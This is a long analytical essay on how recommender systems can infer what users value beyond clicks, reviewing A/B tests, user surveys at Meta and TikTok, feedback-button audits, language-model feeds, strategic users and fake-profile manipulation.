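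Zou and colleagues looked at logs from the shopping site Taobao. People who clicked on many products in one week without buying or saving them were more likely to click less the following week. The researchers take this as a sign that fruitless clicks drive people away. But people who click a lot in a given week will usually have many fruitless clicks, and they are also likely to click less the next week simply because unusually busy weeks tend to precede more ordinary ones. The logs alone can't separate the two explanations.

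The A/B tests avoid this problem. Before them, the service's ranking model had treated every click as a success. In the tests, a click counted fully only if the user watched a larger share of the video than their average. In two groups, the researchers treated shorter views as rejections. In two others, they treated them as weak successes, with less weight the further a view fell below the user's average. Each group had 80,000 users and was compared over seven days with a control group of similar size. Retention here means the share of one day's users who came back the next day.

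| Treatment of short views | Average change in retention | Average change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Rejection, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak success, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak success, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

In three of the four groups, people spent less time on the service and were more likely to return. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues predicts this pattern if the change made the feed less moreish. The evidence is weak, though, because the daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82 to +2.70 per cent and Zou and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their averages also do not all match the daily figures. For group 4, they report an average of 0.58, but the daily figures have a mean of 0.78. All four reported averages are positive, which makes a real effect more likely, but its size remains uncertain.

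It is also unclear whether users regretted the short views. Unless someone watches exactly the same share of every video, some of her views must fall below her average, even if she enjoys them all. A cook who watches the first half of a recipe video and then goes to the kitchen has what she wanted. The researchers measured neither satisfaction nor regret in the A/B tests, so a rise in retention is only indirect evidence of either.

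### Habits and time away

People can return to a platform the next day out of habit. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the users spent 22 per cent less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being. Morewedge and colleagues infer that part of the users' earlier activity had been habitual. If the users had visited Facebook only when it was worth it, four weeks away should have changed their later use less, unless they had found something better to do in the meantime.

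Kleinberg and colleagues also cite work on digital addiction by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which documents self-control problems on social media and suggests that habits may play a large part in overuse. Kleinberg and colleagues' model does not account for habits, because p is the same on every visit. If using an app today makes a person more likely to open it tomorrow, then tomorrow's visit is partly a result of today's use. An operator who switches from measuring session length to measuring retention would reduce some inference errors but could still mistake a habit for a preference.

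### Whose preference counts

All this research treats some of what people do as a mistake by their own standards. A critic can ask why the reflective self should count as the real one, since the man who regrets eating the Doritos also enjoyed them. Kleinberg et al. assume that it does. They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and add that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences".

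One reason to favour the reflective self over the impulsive one is that people do so themselves when they get the chance. The pantry owner bought small bags on purpose, and some users add break reminders to their feeds. People make such arrangements to restrain their impulses, and rarely their deliberation. When people reflect, they can also consider the whole week, including how they will feel afterwards, whereas on impulse they respond only to the next item.

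But people can also misjudge what they want when they reflect. Morewedge and colleagues report that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The list may show what they truly want, or only what they wish they wanted. Someone who values news about the economy may reasonably feel that sports coverage is all she can manage after work. People also often cannot explain their own preferences, so Morewedge and colleagues advise against relying on stated preferences alone. Quick judgements can even be better than careful ones when people have had a lot of practice in a predictable setting.

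Showing a user fewer gossip videos than she clicks on is open to the charge of paternalism, because the operator is overriding her choices for her own good and may only be imposing its own taste. The usual reply is that the operator should follow the user's considered judgement, not its own. The operator also cannot avoid influencing what people watch, because it has to rank the videos somehow, and ranking them by clicks favours the user's impulses.

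This reply works only if the operator knows the user's considered judgement. If it guesses wrongly, she gets a feed that suits neither her impulses nor her considered judgement. The risk is lower when she makes the decision herself, for example by setting a time limit or turning off automatic play, and can reverse it later. It is higher when the operator infers from other people's answers that she would regret something. Kleinberg et al. suggest that if 50-year-olds in a survey regret eating Doritos and 18-year-old athletes do not, a smart pantry could apply this finding to similar people. A 50-year-old who does not regret eating them would then have to override the pantry's settings.

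An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender does not see how anyone could measure whether it serves its users' interests. People would surely prefer its recommendations to random ones, but few rate anything, and most do not want to spend effort adjusting an app. If Netflix ranked films by what people say they want and more subscribers cancelled, it would be hard to tell what the cancellations meant. Netflix also earns money from subscriptions rather than hours of viewing, so if people pay for what they want, its interests should match theirs.

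A subscription gives an operator a reason to care about more than the next click, but continued subscription is a weak measure of value. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user keeps visiting until the expected value of a visit falls below zero, so her staying shows only that she is no worse off than she would be doing something else. Beating random recommendations is an equally low standard. A better test would measure whether people are better off with the recommender than without it. An operator could switch it off for a random group, leave them search and a plain catalogue, and later ask both groups how they felt about the time they had spent. This would detect a recommender that does harm on average, but a recommender could pass and still be much worse for its users than another the operator could have built.

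## Surveys as a check on behaviour

Operators can ask people whether they valued a video. Nobody would answer a question about every video in an evening's feed, so operators ask a small random sample of viewers and train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 specialists from industry and research compared such methods. Five of the seven participating platforms already used surveys about individual items.

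### From a few thousand answers to every ranking

The survey sample needs to be random because people who volunteer opinions are unusual. As Cunningham and colleagues note, a small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments, and some people use feedback buttons far more than others. A survey that appears after randomly chosen videos also reaches people who never like, comment or use those buttons.

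A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large ranking model from scratch. But the existing ranking model already predicts how each viewer will respond to each candidate, and a much smaller model can take those predictions as its inputs. In a simple form, it calculates

P(good answer) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a prediction such as the probability of a like, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in Bayesian personalised ranking. Training on the survey answers sets the weights w and the constant b.

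Suppose training gives b = −1, a weight of 10 for the probability of a like and a weight of 1 for the probability that the viewer finishes the video. A clip with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.8 then has a 57 per cent chance of a good answer. A clip with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.5 has a 73 per cent chance, although the viewer is less likely to finish it. The model has only three parameters, and it can score every candidate for every user, including people who have never seen a survey.

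The system then adds the prediction to the ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's formula as

final score = Σ (weight × probability of a survey answer) + other scores

where the other scores cover likes, follows and similar actions. The answers thus help to determine how much each kind of behaviour counts. But if two videos look identical in all the small model's inputs and viewers regret only one of them, the model will give both the same score.

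The predictions are also rough. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With that correlation, videos whose predicted answers are two standard deviations above the mean get actual answers that are, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above it. The predictions are therefore a poor guide to one viewer's answer about one video, but they can still improve a feed on average over billions of rankings.

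### Who answers

Random sampling determines who sees a question but not who answers it. Suppose a service shows 1,000 surveys to frequent users and 1,000 to occasional ones. Ten per cent of the frequent users answer, and 70 per cent of their answers are positive. Only 2 per cent of the occasional users answer, and 40 per cent of their answers are positive. The raw result is 78 positive answers out of 120, or 65 per cent. The operator can correct for this by dividing each answer by the probability that such a person answers, just as it can divide clicks by the probability that someone saw the item. Both groups then count equally, and the result is 55 per cent.

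TikTok's engineers trained a second model to estimate this probability, partly from how many surveys a person had answered before. They then used the weighted answers to retrain the model that predicts satisfaction. That model gave a video that a viewer disliked a higher risk score than one that a viewer did not dislike 74.2 per cent of the time before retraining and 76.6 per cent afterwards. In A/B tests, the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53 per cent, though Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

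Yu and colleagues could check the accuracy of their predictions only on people who had answered the survey. Weighting the answers assumes that people who answer feel the same as similar people who don't. If viewers who hate a video swipe past both it and the survey, the remaining answers will be too positive, and weights based on users' past behaviour won't fully correct this. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, from Google, deals with the same problem in a system that ranks by predicted satisfaction as well as engagement. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

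### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses surveys to rank Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Its User True Interest Survey asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for uneven sampling and nonresponse, and converts each to a yes or a no.

A small model predicts the survey answer from the main ranking model's predictions and other information about the user and the video. The final ranking modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and lowers those with a low one. Meta also uses the predictions during retrieval, so that more videos suited to a person's interests reach the ranking stage.

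Meta compared the new model's predictions with those of its earlier rule for guessing interests from behaviour.

| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the model found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta does not say how many of the videos were real matches, but both columns imply about 39 per cent. A rule that never predicted a match would therefore have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rule. The survey model is clearly better than the earlier rule, but that rule was a weak baseline, and more than a third of the matches the survey model predicts are still wrong.

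In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta says that retention also improved, but not by how much. It does not report confidence intervals, the length of the test or the response rate.

The higher ratings show that the new ranking gave people more videos they said matched their interests. However, Meta used the same kind of survey to train the model and to judge the result, so the test cannot show whether interest is the right thing to ask about. For example, someone may be very interested in celebrity gossip and still wish she watched less of it.

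### Asking whether people would come back

*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three survey questions. Some users said whether a video had been worth their time, others said how far it matched their interests, and a third group said how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between 58,872 and 76,263 answers across 18 countries from December 2024 to January 2025. The surveys covered videos that users had skipped as well as those they had watched.

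The researchers then tried to predict who would return the next day. Their baseline model used 28 days of past engagement, same-day activity, details of the video and some facts about the user. They added the answers to one survey question at a time and measured how often the model was right.

| Answers added | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 ± 0.3% | 73.0 ± 1.3% |
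| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0 ± 0.3% | 76.0 ± 1.5% |
| Worth your time | 78.0 ± 0.4% | 73.2 ± 1.4% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2 ± 0.3% | 73.1 ± 1.3% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a small model to predict its answers for any user and post. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the system adds a fixed bonus to the ranking score when p is above 0.76. When p is below 0.38, it subtracts

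β × (0.38 − p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a post with p = 0.18 loses 0.10 and a post with p = 0.36 loses 0.01. Posts between the two thresholds keep their scores.

The researchers set the lower threshold so that, leaving neutral answers aside, about 60 per cent of the posts below it would get negative answers. Viewers would have rated the other 40 per cent or so positively, but these posts are demoted too. The penalty grows gradually from zero, which limits the damage when the model's prediction is only slightly below the threshold.

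The table gives the results of a 14-day A/B test, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change (%) | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Rate of skips | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
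| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The paper describes these changes as percentages in one place and as percentage points in another. Sessions per user is a count, so a percentage makes more sense for that measure at least. If so, users made about three more visits for every 10,000 they would otherwise have made, with an interval of 0.4 to 5.6. The paper's table also includes only statistically significant changes, so the results may look more uniform than they were.

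Accuracy rose by five percentage points, but the increase in retention was nowhere near 5 per cent. Knowing a person's survey answer helps predict whether she will return, but slightly reordering the videos does little to change whether she does. The fall in complaints is larger and more convincing, but the small model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so some of the fall may come from demoting posts that the system already expected people to reject.

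### Retention or value

Bakhshi and colleagues prefer their question partly because it better predicts whether users return. That is a reason to choose it if the operator wants people to come back. But a survey meant to find out what users value is supposed to provide evidence that behaviour cannot, and choosing the question for its agreement with behaviour removes much of the reason for asking it.

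Viewers' answers about whether a video was worth their time can differ from their answers about whether they will return for more like it. A woman who has just fixed her tap may say that the repair video was completely worth her time but that she is unlikely to return for more. A man who cannot stop watching pranks may say that he will very likely be back, even though the last one was barely worth his time. A system trained on answers to the question about returning would show more pranks and fewer repair videos.

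The question may also measure a person's habits instead of their response to the video. Someone who opens the app every morning out of habit can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video. Her answer helps predict whether she will return, but not which of two videos to show her. The researchers' data on past engagement should account for some of this habit, and the fall in skips and complaints suggests that the answers carry some information about individual posts.

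"Worth your time" may have failed to predict whether users return because value and return are different things, or because it is a poor question. Cunningham and colleagues call it a low bar, since people rarely choose the lower answers on such scales. Meta's data don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, recall that Neil Hunt of Netflix warned of the same ambiguity. The company judged its recommendations mainly by whether people watched films, and this measure could not show whether someone was getting value from the service or was addicted to it.

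Both Meta studies are the company's own work, and at least the second was short. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks cannot establish long-term value to users. Cunningham and colleagues describe experiments showing that short tests can mislead even about retention. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of the ranking terms that demote poor content such as clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but after two years they were less active.

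### Working back from a trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) estimate value without a survey. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and link it to behaviour through an anchor, an action whose meaning they assume. For Twitter notifications, their anchor is tapping the "See less often" button, which they assume nobody does on something they value. They advise against using likes as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

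Taps on the button are rare, but researchers can use them to estimate how many unwanted notifications there are for each kind of behaviour. Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications and the researchers assume that users value half of them. Users tap the button 100 times, always on one of the 5,000 notifications they don't value, so 2 per cent of unvalued notifications get a tap. If 60 of the taps are on the 4,000 notifications that users clicked, then about 60/0.02 = 3,000 of those were unvalued. Users would have valued only 25 per cent of the notifications they clicked, compared with 50 per cent overall, so a click would be evidence against value.

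An early version of the model had this problem. It estimated the probability of value after a click at 0.316, below the 0.5 it started from, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. Among people who don't value a notification, those who have clicked are more likely to tap the button.

The researchers corrected for this with data on notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed nobody valued. If users clicked on 30 per cent of those, they would also have clicked on about 1,500 of the 5,000 unvalued notifications in the example. The rate of taps after a click is then 60/1,500, or 4 per cent. The other 2,500 clicks, or 62.5 per cent of the total, were on notifications that users valued. In the real data, the correction raised the probability that users valued a notification they clicked on to 0.652.

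Milli and colleagues fitted the corrected model to three days of notifications. It gave a probability of 0.772 after watching a video, 0.836 after clicking on a link and 0.932 after replying. It also handled combinations of actions that a weighted sum would miss. The probability after a long stay was 0.906 if the user had opened Twitter from a notification on her phone's home screen, but 0.641 if she was already in the app when she clicked the notification.

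The method also assumes that tapping the anchor does not affect the other actions in the log, and that once someone has tapped it, her clicks give no further information about whether she valued the item. It misses disappointment that rarely leads to a tap. If people who reply in anger prefer arguing to tapping the button, the model will count their replies as strong signs of value, and the later audit of Twitter's feed found that the ranking selected many angry tweets. The model will make the same mistake with a viewer who regrets an hour of gossip but never rejects any of it.

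Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its probabilities looked reasonable. They chose not to judge it by engagement because that was not what they wanted to measure. As a stronger test, they suggest comparing the model's estimates with survey answers about what people value.

### Separating what tempts people from what enriches them

A service that has both choices and ratings can use the difference between them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the user gets from it by her own standards, and temptation, v, is its immediate appeal. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it:

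choice score = c·u + (1 − c)·v

feedback score = f·u + (1 − f)·v

The crucial assumption is that f is greater than c, meaning that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. Rating gives them more time to think.

Suppose c = 0.25 and f = 0.75. A comedy clip has a choice score of 0.7 and a feedback score of 0.5. Solving the two equations gives it an enrichment of 0.4 and a temptation of 0.8. A documentary with a choice score of 0.4 and a feedback score of 0.8 has an enrichment of 1.0 and a temptation of 0.2. In practice, c and f are also unknown, so the software estimates all these values together by fitting the choices and ratings of many users.

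Recommending the most enriching item is not always best, because the user may ignore it. One of the authors once ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it four months later, unwatched. He or she finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues therefore choose the item that maximises

P(user chooses it) × its enrichment + P(user does something else) × enrichment of the alternative

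The best recommendation depends on what the user would do if she turned it down. Suppose the documentary is worth 1 to her and the clip 0.4, and she would choose the documentary 20 per cent of the time and the clip 90 per cent of the time. If she would otherwise scroll aimlessly elsewhere, worth 0.2, recommending the clip has an expected value of 0.38 and recommending the documentary 0.36. If she would otherwise study for an exam, worth 0.6, the documentary is the better recommendation, at 0.68 against 0.42 for the clip, even though she will probably turn it down.

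Anwar and colleagues tested their method only on simulated behaviour. It did better than ranking by clicks or ratings, but the simulated users followed the researchers' own model. A second test combined real film ratings from the website MovieLens with simulated choices, and assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. Neither test shows whether people's ratings are closer to their considered judgement than their choices are. If someone gives a difficult film five stars because she wants to be a person who enjoys such films, the method still counts that rating as enrichment.

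### Answers from an ideal self

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what American social media users aged 18 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

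The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none. Of the 38 people who met the study's other conditions, 34 showed such a gap. But even someone who divided ten coins as evenly as possible among eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so a single quick reaction could count as a gap. The researchers wanted to know how people explain the gap, so they left out the four people without one and interviewed 20 of the other 34. The study therefore cannot show how common the gap is.

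In the interviews, participants arranged posts for an imagined person and compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by engagement. The feeds they arranged put trustworthy sources higher and, on average, resembled the engagement ranking less than random orders did. Most participants preferred their own version. Four came close to the engagement ranking, two because they thought like a company and two because, despite good intentions, they could not tell which sources were reliable.

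When people arrange a feed for someone else, their choices reflect what they think is proper as well as what they would enjoy. Ekstrand and Willemsen give two reasons why people say one thing and do another. People may not understand their own desires, in which case behaviour is the better guide. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour will reinforce it. An operator cannot tell which reason applies from a single rating, and so would have to ask about people's goals as well as about individual items.

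The wording of survey questions adds to the uncertainty. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to whether a post makes the reader angry and answers to whether it would make people angry. Because most answers on five-point scales are fours and fives, YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through three degrees of good to "absolutely outstanding". An operator can also look for wording that supports a decision it has already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

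One way to check all these questions is to ask people later about the service as a whole. But Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes barely affect overall satisfaction, and that broad measures such as well-being typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. An A/B test needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.05. For a change of 0.01, it needs about 157,000 in each group, which would take two months at 5,000 answers a day across both groups.

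## Signals users send on purpose

A survey reaches only the people an operator selects, but users also send feedback on their own initiative. The operator can recognise a tap on "not interested" as a message, but users don't always use the buttons meant for feedback. When a recommender learns from ordinary behaviour, its designers assume that users' actions aren't messages to the system. This assumption leads to errors when someone likes a song she hates to get more of its genre, or when an outsider creates fake accounts to promote a product, because these actions look like ordinary ones.

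### How a tap changes the ranking

In X's formula, a higher predicted chance of a "not interested" tap lowers a post's score. On Facebook, tapping "Show More" or "Show Less" changes the score of that post and of similar ones, according to Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022). The system therefore has to work out which posts count as similar, because someone who taps "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts about cars or fewer from the cousin.

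Taps are also rare. A person might use these buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Meta's engineers therefore first trained a model on common actions such as likes, then adjusted it using the taps. The model also makes predictions for people who have never used the buttons.

Meta trained a model on posts where users had tapped "Show More", counted as 1, or "Show Less", counted as 0, and left out posts without a tap. The model estimates how likely a user is to choose "Show More" if she taps one of the two buttons. It might predict 0.8 for one post and 0.3 for another, which is enough to change their order. If untapped posts were counted as 0, as is usual, and people tapped "Show More" on one post in 10,000, the model would predict a probability near 0.0001 for almost every post and hardly affect the feed. The drawback of leaving out untapped posts is that all the examples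 come from people who use such buttons, on posts they felt strongly about.

Meta also noticed that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it, perhaps because they have seen enough. They can't express this accurately on a service whose only button is "not interested".

### Whether the buttons work

Mozilla concluded in a 2022 study that YouTube's feedback buttons did little to stop unwanted recommendations. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit of TikTok using automated accounts in the mobile app, is more favourable. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching the cooking videos and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5 per cent of its feed, compared with 8.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything.

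The researchers then copied such an account's viewing history to new accounts so they could compare different reactions from the same starting point. The table shows how much cooking appeared in the next 200 videos, averaged over two accounts for each reaction.

| Reaction to cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then tapped "not interested" | 4.75% |

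The lowest figure did not differ significantly from the figure for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The accounts that tapped to reject cooking videos had watched each one first, so the tap outweighed the effect of watching, which normally leads to more videos of the same kind. This took only about ten taps per account. In ten of fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, tapping reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. The other five runs showed no significant difference.

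Next, some accounts went back to watching the topic. After skipping, this brought significantly more such videos in 11 of the 15 runs, compared with accounts that kept skipping. After tapping "not interested", it did so in 5 of 15. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but it is not always a fault. Someone who has taken up cooking again wants the videos back, while someone trying to give up gambling may watch betting videos on one bad evening and regret it. The log looks the same in both cases, so an operator could find out more by letting users say how long a request should last.

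Many TikTok users complain that the button does not work. Kaplan and colleagues point out that these complaints are compatible with their results, because a clear reduction can still be smaller than people expect. Their automated accounts also had a single interest and rejected every video they recognised as about it, which few people would do. Users may not find the button, since they have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* that only a small minority of users typically adopt such controls.

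Audit results can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that repeating earlier audits after three years gave significantly different results. It adds that TikTok's recommender may ignore deliberate actions in some audit set-ups, which would make its buttons seem less effective than they are.

### Feeds built from instructions

Users can explain their reasons in a written instruction, but not in a tap. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kind of posts they wanted. One participant had asked for news about "my community", so the model asked which region that meant. The other half wrote a second description using written advice on similar points. A language model then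 selected and ranked posts from the social network Bluesky to fit each description.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The second row helps rule out the possibility that people simply do better on a second attempt. With the interview, participants liked 56 per cent of posts, up from 50 per cent, and disliked 22 per cent, down from 28 per cent. Some who preferred their first feed found the interview version repetitive. Others had added so many requirements that they obscured the main one. For example, one participant wanted posts about Star Wars and received some that seemed unrelated.

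Interviewed participants also rated posts from their first feed lower than other participants rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made the interviewed participants think harder about what they wanted. The questions may also have created some of those preferences, since someone who has never thought about tone may form a view when asked whether jokes are acceptable. The study compared only feeds built from participants' descriptions, so it does not show that people would choose such a feed over a platform's own.

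Users can also choose general values instead of topics. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as achievement and caring. A language model estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the system combines these estimates, weighted by the user's priorities. This resembles X's weighted sum, except that the user sets the weights and they apply to a post's content instead of predicted reactions to it.

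In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could distinguish between their X feed ranked by their own values and the feed ranked by engagement, though less easily when they had set many values. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 53 per cent of pairs of posts, barely more than chance (an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 1 is complete agreement and −1 is complete disagreement), so the values made a real difference to the feed. However, recognising a feed that reflects their values doesn't mean that people want to read it.

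Lazar and colleagues argue that recommenders built on language models could do without most behavioural data. Such a system would read posts directly and keep a description of the user's goals that the user could inspect and correct. They see no prohibitive obstacle, but list several unsolved problems, including the cost of computing and how to find candidate posts without a platform's central database. A written goal is still a stated preference, and the user's behaviour may contradict it. If a user asks for serious news and then skips all of it, the designer has to decide whether to follow the instruction or the behaviour.

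### Steering with ordinary actions

Designers of algorithms that learn from people commonly assume that a person's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it, as Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, point out. The assumption fails if users think about what the algorithm will do with their reactions. Let U(Z, B) be what a user gets from responding to item Z with behaviour B. A user who ignores the future chooses the behaviour that makes U as large as possible for the current item. A strategic user maximises the expected total

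U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

over T items, taking into account that what she does now affects which items come later.

Suppose a woman would get 2 points of enjoyment from a celebrity gossip video. She believes that if she watches it, the next ten videos will all be gossip, worth 0.5 each because she soon tires of it. If she skips it, she expects the usual mix, worth 1 each. She expects 2 + 5 = 7 points from watching and 10 from skipping, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed.

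If the system treats the skip as dislike, it may stop showing her gossip altogether, although she would have liked one such video a day. The mistake can also affect people with similar histories, because the system uses her behaviour to make predictions about them. Testing the predictions doesn't reveal the error, because the system predicts that she will skip gossip and she does.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people send signals to a recommender on purpose. They recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions, and analysed data from 657 of them. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. They told a third group neither. Songs were chosen at random for everyone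 in both sessions, so the groups differed only in their beliefs about the system.

Participants who believed likes and dislikes mattered more gave 11.7 of them on average, while those who believed listening time mattered more gave 6.4. The researchers also promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end. This group gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the other half, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the system more.

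Participants may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted. But people told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, although their instructions mentioned neither. The information had about the same effect whether or not participants expected recommendations, which is harder to explain. If they were acting only to get better songs later, it should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Some people may try to make their preferences clear whenever they know which behaviour a system uses. That would still break the assumption, because the number of likes would depend on what people believe about the algorithm as well as on the songs.

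In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described steering recommendations on real services. This figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely. One participant had liked a Blink-182 song they hated during the experiment, hoping to get more punk. Another kept several YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect the recommendations. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of TikTok users in which nearly 60 per cent said they actively tried to influence their feeds.

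*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues the opposite, that users mostly do not behave strategically and have little capacity to plan that far ahead. The surveys do not refute this, since they do not distinguish someone who steers her feed once a week from someone who does it with every tap. The music experiment is better evidence that people adapt, but real services seldom tell users so plainly what counts. Many users may therefore act strategically at times, even if strategic behaviour makes up a small share of logged actions.

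Even a small share of deliberate signals can mislead an operator in an A/B test. Cen and colleagues note that a new algorithm might receive more likes because users are trying to correct its poor recommendations. Publishing a ranking formula can also change what an action means. Anyone who reads X's code can learn that copying a link counts for far more than a like, and a fan may start copying links to promote posts without sending them to anyone.

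### Hiding a popular taste

Haupt and colleagues model a service that records what new users choose and then recommends similar content. Although the service and its users have the same goal, strategic behaviour can make both worse off. People with minority tastes suffer most, because watching something popular makes them look like users with mainstream tastes.

For example, suppose that 80 per cent of users belong to a majority who enjoy 90 per cent of football clips and 10 per cent of chess clips. The other 20 per cent enjoy 60 per cent of each. A new user from the minority sees one clip of each kind and enjoys both. If she watches both, the two explanations are equally likely:

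majority: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072

minority: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072

The system gives her a 50 per cent chance of belonging to the minority. If she skips the football, the figures become 0.008 for the majority and 0.048 for the minority, and the chance rises to 86 per cent. She can therefore get more chess clips by skipping a football clip she would have enjoyed.

Haupt and colleagues find that strategic users can also harm others with the same tastes. Suppose so many minority users skip football on purpose that the system learns they watch only 20 per cent of it. The system then has only a 25 per cent chance of recognising a minority user who honestly watches both clips.

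One proposed remedy is an automatic incognito mode, in which the service promises not to learn from content that nearly everyone likes. If the system in the example ignored football, watching the chess clip would give the user a 60 per cent chance of being recognised, and she could watch the football too. The service could also favour minority content in its recommendations, or choose first clips that reveal more about people's tastes. The model is simplified: it separates learning from recommending and assumes that users know the service's rule, which real users have to guess. But some people already use private browsing to meet the need that the incognito mode addresses.

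### Fake profiles

Outsiders can also send false signals, for example to promote a product or demote a rival's. Collaborative filtering is vulnerable because it uses one person's behaviour to predict another's. Suppose a shop scores products by the share of similar customers who clicked on them. Of 20 people whose histories resemble one customer's, two clicked on a kettle, which gives it a score of 10 per cent. If someone creates 20 accounts that imitate those histories and click on the kettle, the score rises to 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent. Twenty fake accounts can do this even if the shop has a million customers, because the score only counts those with similar histories.

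Some methods that help a system learn from genuine behaviour also make false signals stronger. In the matrix factorisation of Hu and colleagues, confidence grows with repetition, so an account that plays a song 100 times has about 49 times the weight of one that plays it twice. Propensity weighting also magnifies fake clicks in positions where few people look, although clipping the weights limits this effect.

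To find fake accounts, operators often look for ones that behave too much alike or appear at the same time. This assumes that genuine users act independently, but a singer's fans may agree to play her new single all night. Minority users who exaggerate their tastes so that the system will register them could also look suspicious. A strict filter would then remove evidence about the users whose preferences the system predicts least accurately.

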